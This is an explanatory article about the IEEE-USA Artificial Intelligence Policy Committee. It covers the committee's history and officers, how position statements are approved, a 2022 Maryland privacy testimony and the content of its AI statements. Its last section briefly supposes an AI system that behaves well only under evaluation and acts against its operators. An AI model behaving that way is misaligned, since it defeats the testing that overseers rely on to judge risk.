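# The IEEE-USA Artificial Intelligence Policy Committee: membership, remit and outputs

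## What the committee is, what it is for and who has sat on it

The IEEE-USA Artificial Intelligence Policy Committee (AIPC) is a group of volunteer engineers and other specialists that drafts positions on AI policy. IEEE-USA, the American unit of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), presents those positions to Congress, the White House and federal agencies. It convened the first version of the committee around 2017, and the committee has since become permanent and changed its name twice.

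The committee's drafts become official only when IEEE-USA's Board of Directors adopts them, and letters to Washington usually carry the name of IEEE-USA or IEEE. A document on AI under IEEE-USA's letterhead may therefore be the work of this committee, another committee or several contributors.

### IEEE and its American unit

IEEE formed in 1963, when an American society of electrical engineers merged with one of radio engineers. It holds conferences, publishes journals and writes technical standards. Its revenue in 2024 was about $646 million. It now has more than 486,000 members worldwide. About 180,000 of its members are in the United States, according to *Marc Canellas*, a biography of a former committee chair from the technology policy center Silicon Flatirons.

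IEEE created IEEE-USA in 1973 to look after the careers and public policy interests of its American members. An annual assessment on those members is IEEE-USA's main source of funding, according to its *Contact Us* page. IEEE's bylaws charge IEEE-USA with recommending policies that benefit "the members, the profession and the public in the United States".

An engineers' association has reason to lobby the federal government, which funds much of the research engineers do, decides which foreign engineers may work in the United States and writes the patent rules. IEEE-USA's *Priority Issues* (2025), an agenda for Congress, covers all of these subjects, along with energy and space. It also lists ten priorities under AI, data and privacy. Some are what any industry group would ask for, such as research money and a trained workforce. Others could burden companies, such as reducing bias, protecting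 personal privacy and encouraging large commercial platforms to make anonymized data public. IEEE-USA also wants people to understand "what is possible, what is planned, and what is hype".

Members do some of this lobbying in person. In IEEE Spectrum's *Record Number of Members Visit U.S. Congress to Talk Tech Policy* (2025), an IEEE member who led a group of visitors said the group asked lawmakers to maintain funding for federal research bodies, including the National Science Foundation, and to pass the CREATE AI Act. The bill would establish a National AI Research Resource to widen access to the resources needed for AI research. IEEE-USA also sends engineers to work in government as fellows in Congress and, according to its 2025 account, in the State Department and the US Agency for International Development.

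IEEE-USA addresses government in writing through position statements and policy communications. A position statement is a set of public policy recommendations that the Board of Directors has formally adopted. IEEE-USA directs these statements at Congress, the executive branch, the courts, and state and local governments. A policy communication is narrower and is written for a specific occasion. It can be a letter about one bill, a comment on one proposed rule, testimony at a hearing, or a brief in a court case. In January 2024, for example, IEEE-USA wrote to Representative Anna Eshoo in support of the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act.

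That letter is one of fifteen entries in IEEE-USA's *Public Policy Log* (2024), eight of which concern AI. IEEE-USA does not credit the AI committee with any of those eight. Two are comments from IEEE. Another two are responses to the US Patent and Trademark Office on AI and inventions, a subject that fits the remit of IEEE-USA's Intellectual Property Committee at least as well.

### From ad hoc group to standing committee

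The fullest account of why IEEE-USA wanted an AI committee is an article in its online magazine, IEEE-USA InSight. Clifford Lau, a member of the original group, probably wrote it, since it ends with a note about him. A Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus had just formed in the House of Representatives. According to the article, private companies and universities agreed that governing AI took more technical expertise than the federal government had. IEEE-USA convened the Artificial Intelligence Ad Hoc Policy Committee to provide some of that expertise.

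The article warned that talk of killer robots and of AI taking over the world might push politicians into laws based more on Hollywood than on real systems. It also warned against too little oversight, because a conspicuous failure could provoke rules that stifled whole industries or failed to protect the public. One example of such a failure was a fatal crash of a Tesla in partially automated driving mode, which it said could set the technology back many years. Its other examples were a wrong medical diagnosis, a bad stock trade and a break-in to a public safety system.

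The article responded to the fear that AI might escape human control by citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". It also raised the possibility of international agreements on autonomous weapons. Although it was a magazine article and not an adopted position, it suggests that the group was at first enthusiastic about the technology, concerned with ordinary engineering safety, and impatient with talk of runaway machines.

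In 2017 the ad hoc committee produced IEEE-USA's first position statement on AI, which covered research, the workforce and regulation. By 2018, when Mina Hanna was chair, it had become the Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems Policy Committee (sometimes shortened to AI/AS Policy Committee). "Autonomous systems" covers machines such as drones and self-driving cars, which much of the InSight article was about.

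The committee took its present name, which leaves out "autonomous systems", between 2018 and 2022. In a statement on online content moderation that reached the Maryland legislature in 2022, IEEE-USA said its "Artificial Intelligence Policy Committee" had drafted it. An undated notice from Clarkson University, in New York State, was probably written soon after the change, because it uses the new name but its web link still ends in "aiaspc", the initials of the old one.

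The AI Policy Committee is no longer temporary. A March 2026 copy of IEEE-USA's committee directory lists it among the regular committees, separately from ad hoc groups.

### Remit

IEEE's AI website says, under *Related Initiatives & Committees*, that the AIPC "works to ensure effective federal laws, regulations, and R&D resources", the last meaning government support for research and development. IEEE adds that the committee brings together IEEE members with experience and expertise in AI systems, and that it advocates for members' legislative and regulatory needs through positions the board has adopted. Those positions guide comments on agency rules and lobbying of Congress and the administration. The emphasis is on federal policy, although the Maryland filing shows that a statement can also be used at state level.

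The AI committee is one of five policy committees at IEEE-USA. Pellish (2025), in *IEEE-USA Space Policy Committee*, a set of slides for the governing board of IEEE's aerospace society, listed the others as energy, intellectual property, research and development, and space. Pellish chairs the space committee, which IEEE-USA launched in July 2025, and wrote that its members share news among themselves and write position statements. When asked, they join meetings with Congress and the administration and help draft federal policy documents. The AI committee presumably does much the same work, though Pellish described only the newer space committee.

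IEEE and IEEE-USA are not quite consistent about whom the committee represents. IEEE writes that the AIPC "represents IEEE in the United States" and that its positions reflect a consensus of IEEE's US-based members. But IEEE-USA asks readers not to attribute its position statements to IEEE or any other part of the organization. In the Maryland filing, IEEE-USA described the text more modestly as "the considered judgment of a group of U.S. IEEE members with expertise".

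IEEE-USA's own outline of how a statement is approved lists committees, officers and the board, but not a vote of the membership. "Consensus" here therefore most likely means agreement among the people IEEE-USA entrusted with the subject, and a position statement should not be read as a survey of what 180,000 American engineers think about AI.

### Officers and members

Neither IEEE-USA's directory nor IEEE's AI website lists the committee's officers, members or size. In April 2026 IEEE listed the committee as "at capacity and not seeking new members", which implies an unstated limit on its size. The names that follow come mostly from biographies posted by employers, publishers and conference organizers. Few of these are dated, so the order of events is partly inferred.

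Hanna is the earliest chair on record. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, described Hanna as a senior software consultant at Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips. Hanna had earlier worked on Intel's Atom processors for six years. While chairing the AI committee, Hanna was also vice chair of IEEE-USA's Research and Development Policy Committee and ran the government relations committee of IEEE's Central Texas section. Lau, the member from the ad hoc period, also sat on the research and development committee, so the AI group seems to have drawn at first on people who already did policy work for IEEE-USA.

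Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez was a vice chair. The policy firm RegHorizon, in *Dr. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez*, listed the post as vice chair of the "AI/AS Policy Committee" at IEEE in Washington. It does not mention IEEE-USA, but no other group in these records fits the name and the city. The older name suggests that Gutierrez served before the committee was renamed. Gutierrez's degrees on record are in finance and political science, development administration and public policy analysis, not engineering. At the time, Gutierrez held a fellowship in AI governance at Arizona State University's law school, after working at the RAND Corporation.

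Gutierrez also worked as a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI. The institute's page *Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez* credits the researcher with a database of more than 600 "soft law" programs for AI, meaning guidance, principles and standards that create expectations but that government does not directly enforce. The page does not mention the IEEE-USA post, so it is unclear whether the two jobs overlapped.

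Jeanna Matthews, a professor of computer science at Clarkson University, became vice chair and later chair. Clarkson's undated notice of the appointment as vice chair mentions a grant Matthews had received for 2018–2019 and describes Matthews as a sitting member of the council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. Matthews served on that council from 2015 to 2022, according to *Scholars Council*, a list of researchers attached to the nonprofit institute Data & Society, so the appointment was made between 2018 and 2022.

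Matthews's dates as chair are less certain. Data & Society and a short biography at Clarkson University both describe Matthews as "a Chair" of the committee but give no years. Data & Society probably wrote its entry in 2022 or later, since it gives an end date for the council term, but that shows only that Matthews had become chair by the time of writing.

In *Marc Canellas*, the national security law site Just Security introduced Canellas as a "voting member" of the committee, under its older name. He was then a first-year law student at New York University. He already had a doctorate in aerospace engineering and had been a congressional fellow in the office of Representative Derek Kilmer, sponsored by IEEE and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. By the time of a later biography from Silicon Flatirons, he was a public defender in Maryland specializing in forensic evidence,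 and a past chair of the committee who sat on its advisory board. The title "voting member" suggests that some participants do not vote.

There is evidence of three chairs (Hanna, Matthews and Canellas), two vice chairs (Gutierrez and Matthews) and one other member, Lau. Hanna probably served first, since the evidence links Hanna to the committee's older name. IEEE-USA's directory does not show whether Matthews or Canellas served next, or who chairs the committee now.

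The five people include a chip engineer, an academic computer scientist, a policy scholar and an engineer who became a defense lawyer, which is a wider mix than "engineers' association" might suggest. They are too few to represent the whole committee, especially since four of them are known because they held office. Only Hanna has a documented job at a technology company, and none of the five biographies mentions work for a developer of leading AI models.

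Matthews and Canellas also share a specialty in DNA software used in criminal cases. Matthews has studied how the programs differ, and Canellas advises defense lawyers on them and on face recognition. In May 2024 IEEE-USA sent comments on President Biden's executive order on AI to the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department. IEEE-USA's log does not identify who drafted the comments, and the two people's shared expertise is not enough to show that the committee did.

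### Other IEEE bodies with similar names

IEEE has many AI groups, and most are not involved in lobbying. The IEEE page that describes the AIPC also covers groups on AI education, hardware, health care, power grids and speech processing. Three other bodies are easier to confuse with the committee.

The IEEE Computer Society's AI Standards Committee oversees technical standards that companies and laboratories can choose to follow. The society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* gives the committee's scope as standards for the "governance and practice" of AI in machine learning, algorithms and the use of data. The committee does not tell Congress what to enact, though the word "governance" makes it easy to confuse with the policy committee. Its members are international, and the society publishes their names and affiliations. They include people from Alibaba, Huawei and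 China Telecommunications Corporation, as well as from universities in Spain and Colombia. In contrast, the policy committee speaks for IEEE's American members, and its parent organization lobbies for American leadership in AI.

IEEE's Global Policy Caucus handles public policy for the worldwide organization. *About The Global Policy Caucus* lists all seventeen members for 2026, with Robby Robson as chair. The caucus advises IEEE's president and board on policy and oversees the process for IEEE position statements, which the IEEE Board of Directors approves on behalf of the global membership. IEEE also lets its units issue their own statements within their geographic, technical or mission scope, as long as these don't contradict approved IEEE positions. This rule allows IEEE-USA to take a view on American AI law without first asking members in other countries to agree.

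The third body is the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which had its own policy committee. Hanna co-chaired that committee while chairing the IEEE-USA one, according to BRINK's *Chair of the IEEE-USA Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems Policy Committee*, a contributor profile on a business news site. An IEEE document about AI from those years with Hanna's name on it could therefore have come from either group.

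## How a position is drafted, approved and used

According to IEEE-USA's *Policy Positions*, the AI committee approves a draft, the Vice President of Government Relations and the Government Relations Council review it, and it then goes through a communications review before IEEE-USA's Board of Directors makes a decision. IEEE also reviews the draft before it becomes a position statement.

### From draft to adoption

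The committee can write a statement itself or review one that began elsewhere, and a draft it does not approve goes no further. Its members may include liaisons from IEEE's technical societies and regional and local branches. The committee probably decides most of a statement's content, since it is the only body in the process that IEEE-USA describes as having expertise in the subject.

It is unclear how the AI committee picks its subjects, but the example of the new space committee suggests that the chair may propose them. Pellish, who chairs the space committee, presented seven possible themes for its positions, from microelectronics to international collaboration, before its first membership meeting.

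The draft then goes to the vice president and the council, who "review" it, in IEEE-USA's wording, whereas the committee and the board approve it. The vice president and council may be able to send a draft back, but IEEE-USA's outline does not give them an explicit veto. IEEE-USA does not define the communications review. It presumably deals with wording and presentation more than policy, though wording and policy are hard to separate in a text meant for congressional staff.

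The board makes the final decision within IEEE-USA and can stop any statement. Of these steps, IEEE itself requires only the board's approval, and IEEE-USA added the rest. IEEE's Policies (2017) let each unit design its own process as long as the unit's governing body approved the result.

IEEE-USA sets out the detailed procedure in Section 10 of its Operations Manual and in a guide to developing statements. Its public outline has no voting thresholds or review periods, so a reader can't tell whether a bare majority of the committee could advance a contested draft.

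The outline also ends at IEEE-USA's board, but IEEE requires another review. Under the 2017 rules, a unit had to submit every statement to IEEE's Global Public Policy Committee before issuing it, and had to resolve any problems the reviewers found. The Global Policy Caucus now does this work, and IEEE currently tells units to send it their statements for "review and approval". It therefore seems that an international group of volunteers can delay an IEEE-USA position on US law.

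That power is probably narrower than it sounds, because the eight criteria IEEE gave its reviewers in 2017 did not include whether the recommendation was a good idea. Reviewers considered whether a draft conflicted with IEEE policy, affected IEEE's business interests, raised legal questions, strayed outside the unit's subject or territory, or needed input from other units. They also checked that the text was clear and that the unit had followed its own procedures and used the logos correctly.

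IEEE-USA is also well placed to anticipate problems. IEEE lists Russell Harrison, IEEE-USA's director of government relations, as one of two staff members for the caucus.

### Consultation and consistency

Two rules limit what the committee can put in a statement. The first is that IEEE-USA consults other parts of IEEE, without giving them a veto, when a draft raises issues of specific concern to them. IEEE-USA gives standards as its example, and the AI committee's work easily touches on them. *Democratic Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), one of two AI statements that the IEEE-USA board adopted that November, includes recommendations on international standards and the abuse of patents within them. IEEE's standards arm and IEEE-USA's Intellectual Property Committee both had an obvious interest in that passage. The statement credits only the AI committee, so it does not show whether either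 of the others commented.

The second rule, restated in IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026), prohibits contradicting IEEE's global positions. IEEE said in 2017 that its own statements would usually address an issue broadly, so that units could add detail or a local perspective. IEEE-USA can therefore be more specific than IEEE, and the rule does not restrict it on issues where IEEE has no position.

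### Whom a statement represents

Anyone may reproduce an IEEE-USA position statement, which carries no copyright, as long as they credit only IEEE-USA. IEEE-USA's *Privacy, Equity, and Justice in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) closes with the same "considered judgment" disclaimer as the other statement from November 2021.

IEEE prescribed almost exactly this disclaimer for every unit's statements, with blanks for the unit's name. IEEE-USA added "U.S." before "IEEE members", put the AI Policy Committee in the first blank and put itself in the second. If it had written "IEEE-USA" in both, nothing in the disclaimer would have connected these two statements to the committee.

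IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees* uses the word "consensus", though the approval chain includes no poll of members. The best argument for the word is that members help choose who runs the organization. IEEE said in 2017 that members elected by their peers govern it, directly or indirectly, at every level. On that view, a position the board adopts represents engineers roughly as a statute represents voters. The board then has a right to speak for members, but its adoption of a position doesn't show that they agree with it.

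Under IEEE's 2017 rules, units were normally to stay silent where there was no broad consensus, unless they acknowledged "the contrary views of a significant minority". As an alternative, IEEE suggested a white paper, which lays out the options without recommending any.

The November 2021 statements cover content moderation and legal liability for harm from AI, and neither acknowledges a contrary view. IEEE-USA then counted nearly 150,000 US members, who are unlikely to have all agreed about either subject. Perhaps everyone who took part in the drafting did agree, but it is also possible that nobody asked the members who would have objected.

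IEEE applies a similar test to position statements that individual members submit to the caucus. IEEE says the caucus approves only those with "broad support across IEEE's membership", but does not explain how the caucus measures support. IEEE's instructions on what happens after approval are still placeholder text.

### From statement to letter

An adopted position statement is mainly useful as a basis for IEEE-USA to write to government about particular bills and rules. Under the 2017 rules, every letter, comment, speech or testimony had to be based on an approved position statement and make clear whether it was on behalf of IEEE or one of its units. The chief officer of the unit's governing body, presumably the president in IEEE-USA's case, had to approve it. The rules did not specify who should sign, but they gave a committee chair no power to send a letter in IEEE-USA's name.

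The same chief officer could waive the requirement for an underlying statement "in exceptional circumstances" if given a good reason and shown the text beforehand. A letter on AI in IEEE-USA's name may therefore not be based on a committee statement.

The current rule is looser in one respect. IEEE now says that communications, including social media posts, must be consistent with an approved position statement or white paper. White papers are a weak check on advocacy because their contents do not necessarily reflect IEEE-USA's views, according to IEEE-USA's *White Papers*, and because it would be hard for a letter supporting a bill to contradict a document that makes no recommendations.

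IEEE-USA may also sign joint letters with outside organizations if the shared position fits its own statements. Court briefs follow a separate procedure.

In 2017, IEEE encouraged individual members to contact officials as private citizens. It allowed them to use approved statements and mention their volunteer posts, but they had to make clear that they were not representing IEEE.

### The Maryland testimony

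The two November 2021 statements reached a state legislature within about two months. Senator Susan Lee had filed Senate Bill 11, the Maryland Online Consumer Protection and Child Safety Act, which would have regulated how companies handled personal data. Jeanna Matthews, the Clarkson University computer scientist, supported the bill.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* lists Matthews as a witness before the Senate Finance Committee on January 26, 2022, and the House Economic Matters Committee on March 30. Matthews filed the same five documents each time: a letter, the two IEEE-USA statements, an article by Matthews on targeted advertising and extremism, and a 2017 statement on algorithms from the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery.

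The letter, Matthews (2022), is on Clarkson letterhead and uses the first person. Matthews signed it as co-chair of the IEEE-USA committee. The dates of the committee's officers are uncertain, but the signature shows that Matthews was co-chair by January 2022.

It is not entirely clear whether Matthews was writing personally or for IEEE-USA. The witness list has no organization beside the name, and Matthews did not claim in the letter that IEEE-USA had endorsed the bill. Both facts suggest personal testimony. But Matthews told senators what "IEEE-USA recommends", and did not include the explicit disclaimer that IEEE's 2017 rules called for when members acted for themselves. A senator reading quickly could have taken the letter as IEEE-USA's view of the bill.

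The statements also did not fully match the case for a state law. In the privacy statement, IEEE-USA asked for a comprehensive data protection law "at the federal level" and complained that the existing patchwork of federal and state laws lacked coherence. Another state law might have made the patchwork worse. Matthews left out the words about the federal level when summarizing the recommendation for the senators.

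Still, this was a defensible use of the text. Matthews quoted the statement, in which IEEE-USA regretted the lack of a federal law, and argued that Maryland could help strengthen protections nationally. IEEE-USA had itself noted that California's privacy law changed what companies did worldwide.

The most specific argument in the letter was Matthews's own. The bill dealt with data that companies had stripped of names, and Matthews explained why removing names often fails to hide people's identities. A phone's usual location at night is probably its owner's home, and its usual location by day is probably a workplace. Together, these places can be enough to identify someone from public sources. The IEEE-USA statements have nothing this concrete on the subject, but they added evidence that a national engineering body wanted stronger privacy law in general.

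Consumer Reports and the children's media group Common Sense Media also testified in favor. Opponents included the technology trade group TechNet, the wireless industry association CTIA, the Maryland Chamber of Commerce and the state's judiciary.

The Finance Committee then removed the substance of the bill. The Maryland General Assembly's *Amendments to Senate Bill 11* struck out eighteen pages of privacy provisions and created a workgroup to study the subject. The legal blog Byte Back dated this change to March 11 and the Senate's unanimous vote for the new version to March 17. By the time Matthews filed the same papers in the House, the provisions they supported were no longer in the bill.

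The House committee rejected even the study, giving the bill an unfavorable report on April 8. The Maryland General Assembly's *Workgroup on Online Consumer Personal Information Privacy* (2022) records no progress after that. The IEEE-USA statements had no apparent effect on the outcome.

### Speed, revision and openness

The Maryland case shows why the approval chain is useful. Matthews could give legislators two finished texts that a national board had adopted, which carry more weight than one professor's opinion.

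Board approval takes time. Agencies often give the public only a month or two to comment on a proposal, and the board may not meet in that period. In 2011, the year for which an archived schedule survives, IEEE-USA planned four board meetings, with almost five months between those in June and November. The calendar may be different now, but any board that meets a few times a year will struggle to adopt a new statement in time to answer an agency's request, so it makes sense to adopt broad statements in advance and apply them as needed.

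The IEEE Computer Society's *Policies & Procedures Manual and Operations Handbooks* (2024) allows the society's Executive Committee to approve a position statement when an issue cannot wait for the next board meeting. IEEE-USA's public outline has no equivalent for position statements, though the waiver in IEEE's 2017 rules serves the same purpose for letters.

In 2017, IEEE asked units to review each statement annually and to update or withdraw it as needed. A statement expired on the December 31 following the third anniversary of its approval unless the unit renewed it or set a different date. If that rule still applies, the two statements from November 2021 lapsed at the end of 2024 unless the board renewed them, and anything it adopted in 2023 will lapse at the end of 2026. Even broad statements can go out of date in that time. The 2021 statements predate the release of ChatGPT by a year,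 and on this schedule they could have remained official policy for two years after it.

In 2017, IEEE required its units to submit final statements and letters, but not drafts, for posting on a free public website. The Computer Society allows its subgroups to publish draft positions if they are prominently labelled as not approved by the board. IEEE-USA once posted summaries of its board meetings, and those for 2007 to 2011 were online in 2011.

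The AI committee does not appear to have published minutes, vote counts or dissents. Its two statements from November 2021 give the committee's name and the month of adoption, but not the drafters' names or the result of any vote. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether everyone on the committee supported a statement or it barely passed.

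## What the position statements recommend

The aims of IEEE-USA's AI positions have changed little since 2017. IEEE summarized the first statement as four priorities: a qualified workforce, research to keep the United States in the lead, regulation that protects the public while "fostering a robust AI industry", and public understanding of AI's rewards and risks. IEEE-USA repeated all four in nearly the same words in its 2025 agenda for Congress.

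The committee made its most specific demands on companies in November 2021. Its 2023 text, *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is broader and mostly milder, and is IEEE-USA's latest AI position on record.

### The statements and their dates

| Date | Statement | Who drafted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Artificial Intelligence Research, Development, and Regulation* | The committee, in its ad hoc form |
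| July 2020 | *Artificial Intelligence: Accelerating Inclusive Innovation by Building Trust* | Probably the committee, whose initials are in one copy's file name |
| June 2021 | *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | Probably the committee, which drafted the 2023 version |
| November 2021 | *Democratic Use of Artificial Intelligence* | The committee |
| November 2021 | *Privacy, Equity, and Justice in Artificial Intelligence* | The committee |
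| November 2021 | *Artificial Intelligence: Jobs, Education, Workforce, and Diversity* | Unknown |
| November 17, 2023 | *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, new version | The committee |

Some of these dates are inferred. *RFI Response* (2018), IEEE-USA's comments on federal research strategy, dates the first statement to 2016, but the linked file's name ends in "0217" and IEEE-USA's magazine gives 2017. The months for the 2020 statement and the first version of *Effective Governance* also come from file names.

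The evidence for the jobs statement is a citation in *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Palacio, 2023), which lists it among IEEE-USA's positions. Ed Palacio, then IEEE-USA's president, was answering questions from the White House science office. The committee later cited the 2020 statement on international agreements, democratic governance and access to evidence in court, which gives some idea of what it covers.

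The 2021 version of *Effective Governance* started with the workforce and the public, according to a summary by NIGP (2023), an association for government purchasing officials, while the 2023 version starts with the design and testing of AI systems. The 2023 version has a passage on the errors and biases of large language models, which is probably new, since ChatGPT came out between the two versions. It no longer has a separate recommendation on giving government more access to technical expertise, although that was the reason IEEE-USA gave for creating the committee.

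### Testing, disclosure and redress

In the November 2021 privacy statement, IEEE-USA singled out AI used for hiring, credit, criminal justice, health care and the allocation of public resources. It wanted the government to require openness about these systems' training data and to make independent verification and validation possible. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its intended use. A program that ranks job applicants could pass verification by applying its rules exactly, yet fail validation because the rules favor weak candidates.

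The same statement describes what should happen when a system makes a mistake about someone. A person refused a loan, for example, could inspect and dispute the data behind the decision, question the result and contact a human team required to investigate promptly. The system would also have to produce an explanation that people could examine.

The requirement to explain AI decisions is harder to meet than it looks. In 2018 IEEE-USA listed explaining and verifying deep neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, as a subject for long-term research. Three years later the committee proposed to require explanations by law, but did not say what should happen when nobody can supply a reliable one. Taken literally, the rule would keep some accurate systems out of use. That may be reasonable in a criminal case, but the committee did not discuss the trade-off.

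The committee acknowledged that making a system more accurate can conflict with making it fairer to vulnerable groups. It recommended mandatory metrics and standards in response, but did not say which goal should be compromised, or by how much.

Much of the November 2021 material concerns online platforms. The privacy statement would require platforms to tell users why they are seeing a suggestion, who paid for it and whether they are dealing with a person or an AI system. The democracy statement says platforms should not rely on AI alone to moderate content, because it cannot detect harmful material accurately enough. It also recommends that platforms give researchers the data to look for manipulation.

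The democracy statement also calls for government guidelines that limit the spread of deepfakes and "factually incorrect" messages without affecting anyone's freedom of expression. Doing both is probably impossible, because American law protects much false speech and someone would have to decide what was false. The committee recognized that the two aims must be balanced but did not suggest who should do it.

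The committee's 2023 recommendations on testing and accountability were looser than its 2021 recommendations on manipulation. All five of the 2021 recommendations, which are in the privacy statement, begin with "require", but only one of the seven from 2023 does. It would make organizations conduct "AI audit assessments" that document how automated decision systems affect people inside and outside the organization. The committee did not say that the auditor must be independent, that anyone must publish the results, or that a bad result should stop a system from being used.

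Under one much stricter sentence in the 2023 text, any AI system likely to cause harm "must be properly vetted", whatever its use. The 2021 requirements for independent checks applied to particular uses, such as hiring and health care. The 2023 sentence could cover a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it. But a company and its critics could both claim to agree with it, because the committee did not explain what proper vetting is, who does it or how likely the harm must be.

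The 2023 statement recommends that courts allow disclosure of proprietary information about AI systems when the law requires it as evidence, with protective orders to keep trade secrets confidential. A defendant could then examine the software behind a forensic result without the vendor's code becoming public. The 2023 statement cites the 2020 statement for this recommendation, so the idea probably predates the current version.

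### Research money

In an article that Clifford Lau probably wrote about the 2017 statement, IEEE-USA InSight complained that federal spending on robotics and intelligent systems was due to fall from $225 million to $220.5 million in a year. In its 2018 comments, IEEE-USA asked the government to double that budget in fiscal 2020 and aim for $1 billion within five years.

In its 2023 position, the committee called investment in AI research and infrastructure a bipartisan priority and wanted it to produce more and better AI organizations of every size. The committee gave no figures, which makes sense because a budget target goes out of date quickly and IEEE-USA can put one in a letter.

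In November 2021 the committee also asked for funding to study how algorithms disadvantage particular groups and how AI affects human rights. The 2023 section on investment has only a phrase about "mitigating any associated risks", which is nearly identical to one in the 2017 article. Much of the language on competition for talent also matches. The committee seems to have reused text from one statement to the next, which helps explain why its positions are so consistent.

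IEEE-USA (2026) still relied on the research and workforce themes in June, when it urged a House committee to pass two AI bills.

### Workforce and public trust

In 2023 the committee recommended encouraging students to take AI-related degrees, including degrees outside science and engineering, and developing continuing education for people already working. It also wanted to attract and keep international students by "reducing uncertainty in immigration policy". IEEE-USA was more specific in its 2025 agenda for Congress, where it called for more employment-based visas, an easier route to permanent residence for foreigners with advanced American degrees, and reform of the H-1B and L work visas.

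The 2023 text has much less on people who lose work to AI. It mentions retraining, but mainly as a way to supply employers with skilled workers and keep the country competitive. The InSight article had treated job loss as an open question because nobody knew how many jobs AI would create for each one it destroyed. It argued that public trust would depend partly on whether the government helped displaced workers find good jobs.

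Palacio went further in a July 2023 letter, suggesting better unemployment benefits, job-transition programs and other support for displaced workers. The letter cited IEEE-USA's 2021 jobs statement alongside these suggestions, so that statement may address displacement.

IEEE-USA's position on public attitudes changed between 2018 and 2023. Its 2018 comments treat "public acceptance" of AI as a goal. By 2023 the committee wanted to "calibrate" trust, so that people trust a system about as much as it deserves. It wanted people to know when they are dealing with AI, how competent it is, how its safety has been evaluated and who is legally accountable. The newer wording allows for the possibility that people who learn all this might well accept the technology less.

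### Soft law, binding law and liability

In 2018 IEEE-USA warned the government not to "overregulate or inhibit private sector innovation". The November 2021 privacy statement supports considerably more regulation. It calls for a federal data protection law that would limit what companies collect and how they use it, require clearer notice and real consent, and give people the right to see and delete their data and to opt out of tracking. The 2023 text calls only for "clear governance" of personal information. This may not have been a retreat, because the privacy statement was presumably still in force.

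The 2023 text also sets out how to choose between binding law and soft law, such as guidance and voluntary standards. The committee recommended regulation "when enforcement is prized" and soft law where flexibility and experimentation are valuable, though it said soft law should not be an excuse to suspend ethical principles.

The 2023 text gives lawmakers nearly circular guidance on when to legislate. Under its recommendation, hiring software needs a binding rule if enforcement matters. The committee could have used the 2021 list of critical applications to distinguish uses that need binding rules from those that don't, but the 2023 text does not connect the list to that distinction.

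It also accepts binding rules "at the national or local level" without saying which should prevail in a conflict, a question that has since become one of the main disputes in American AI policy. According to *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress later declined to pass a similar measure in a defense bill. IEEE-USA could cite its complaint about a patchwork of data laws to support a federal override, or the 2023 wording to oppose one.

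The committee wanted the government, before writing new rules, to check whether existing law already offers a model, especially law on other complex computer technologies. It also wanted the government to require that standards be developed through a market-driven process based on consensus, openness and a right of appeal. IEEE develops standards through a consensus process, so it has an institutional interest in this recommendation.

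The statements are firmest in tone but least specific on liability. In 2021 the committee asked for "clear statutory culpability" for organizations in the AI supply chain that harm people, groups or the environment. In 2023 it asked for legislation to hold "designers, developers, and/or deployers" accountable and to prevent immunity from liability, but no longer mentioned harm to the environment.

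Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that a vendor built on another company's model, and the tool misses a cancer. The 2023 position implies that the law should not shield all three from liability, but its use of "and/or" leaves open which of them pays. The committee also did not say whether the patient must prove carelessness or only that a faulty product caused harm, the question lawyers would spend most of their time arguing.

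Palacio's letter, four months earlier, had listed stronger tools: registration and licensing for certain high-risk systems, third-party audits, and a limited right for private parties to sue, modeled on the Clayton Act, an antitrust law. The November position includes none of these. The omission does not establish that the committee rejected them, because the letter presented them largely as options to consider and there is no published record of the committee's discussions.

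The 2023 statement is more ambitious on international rules than the 2021 democracy statement, which focused on a framework among allies and "like-minded" countries. In 2023 the committee wanted the United States to lead cooperation that included developing countries, and to help create an international governance "scheme or entity". It did not say what powers such a body should have.

### Open-source models and misleading tests

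The 2023 text briefly discusses open-source AI, which outsiders can download, run and modify. This technical problem has become more important since. The committee saw the value of open-source AI's "cooperative nature" and the danger of giving people access to harmful capabilities "that are scalable". A person with a harmful program can run many copies of it, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

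The committee identified a conflict and recommended that the government assess the best approaches and propose "holistic alternatives". It did not say whether some models are too dangerous to release, or whether developers should be held responsible for what others do with a released model.

The committee also asked for ways to identify features of AI systems that could cause current testing, certification and investigation methods to mislead people about risk or the cause of a malfunction. For example, a system may do well in a test because the test resembles its training data, then fail in a hospital whose patients are different. If the hospital stopped checking the system because of a certificate based on that test, it would be worse off than with no certificate.

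The committee relied on audits and vetting to prevent harm but warned that the methods behind them may be unreliable. This warning is probably the most useful technical point in the document, and it complicates the rest. The committee did not say what a regulator should do when a test cannot establish whether a system is safe. The regulator could delay the system, restrict its use or let it proceed with monitoring, and these options have very different consequences.

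### Loss of control over advanced AI

Neither the 2023 statement nor the 2021 statements on privacy and democracy discuss the possibility that an advanced AI system could act against its operators' wishes without their being able to readily stop it. The failures the committee listed for large language models were errors in text and mathematics, impossible images and hurtful biases. Its general warning about harm includes "critical failures" and loss of life, but the committee did not attribute any of these problems to a system pursuing its own aims.

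Some recommendations are still relevant. The warning about misleading tests would apply to a system that behaved well only under evaluation, and the vetting requirement covers any likely harm. IEEE-USA's 2018 comments also asked for research on "fail-safe" AI and on building ethical principles into autonomous systems. But those comments are not a position statement, and the adopted text gives IEEE-USA little basis for answering if Congress asks when a developer should stop training or shut down a model.

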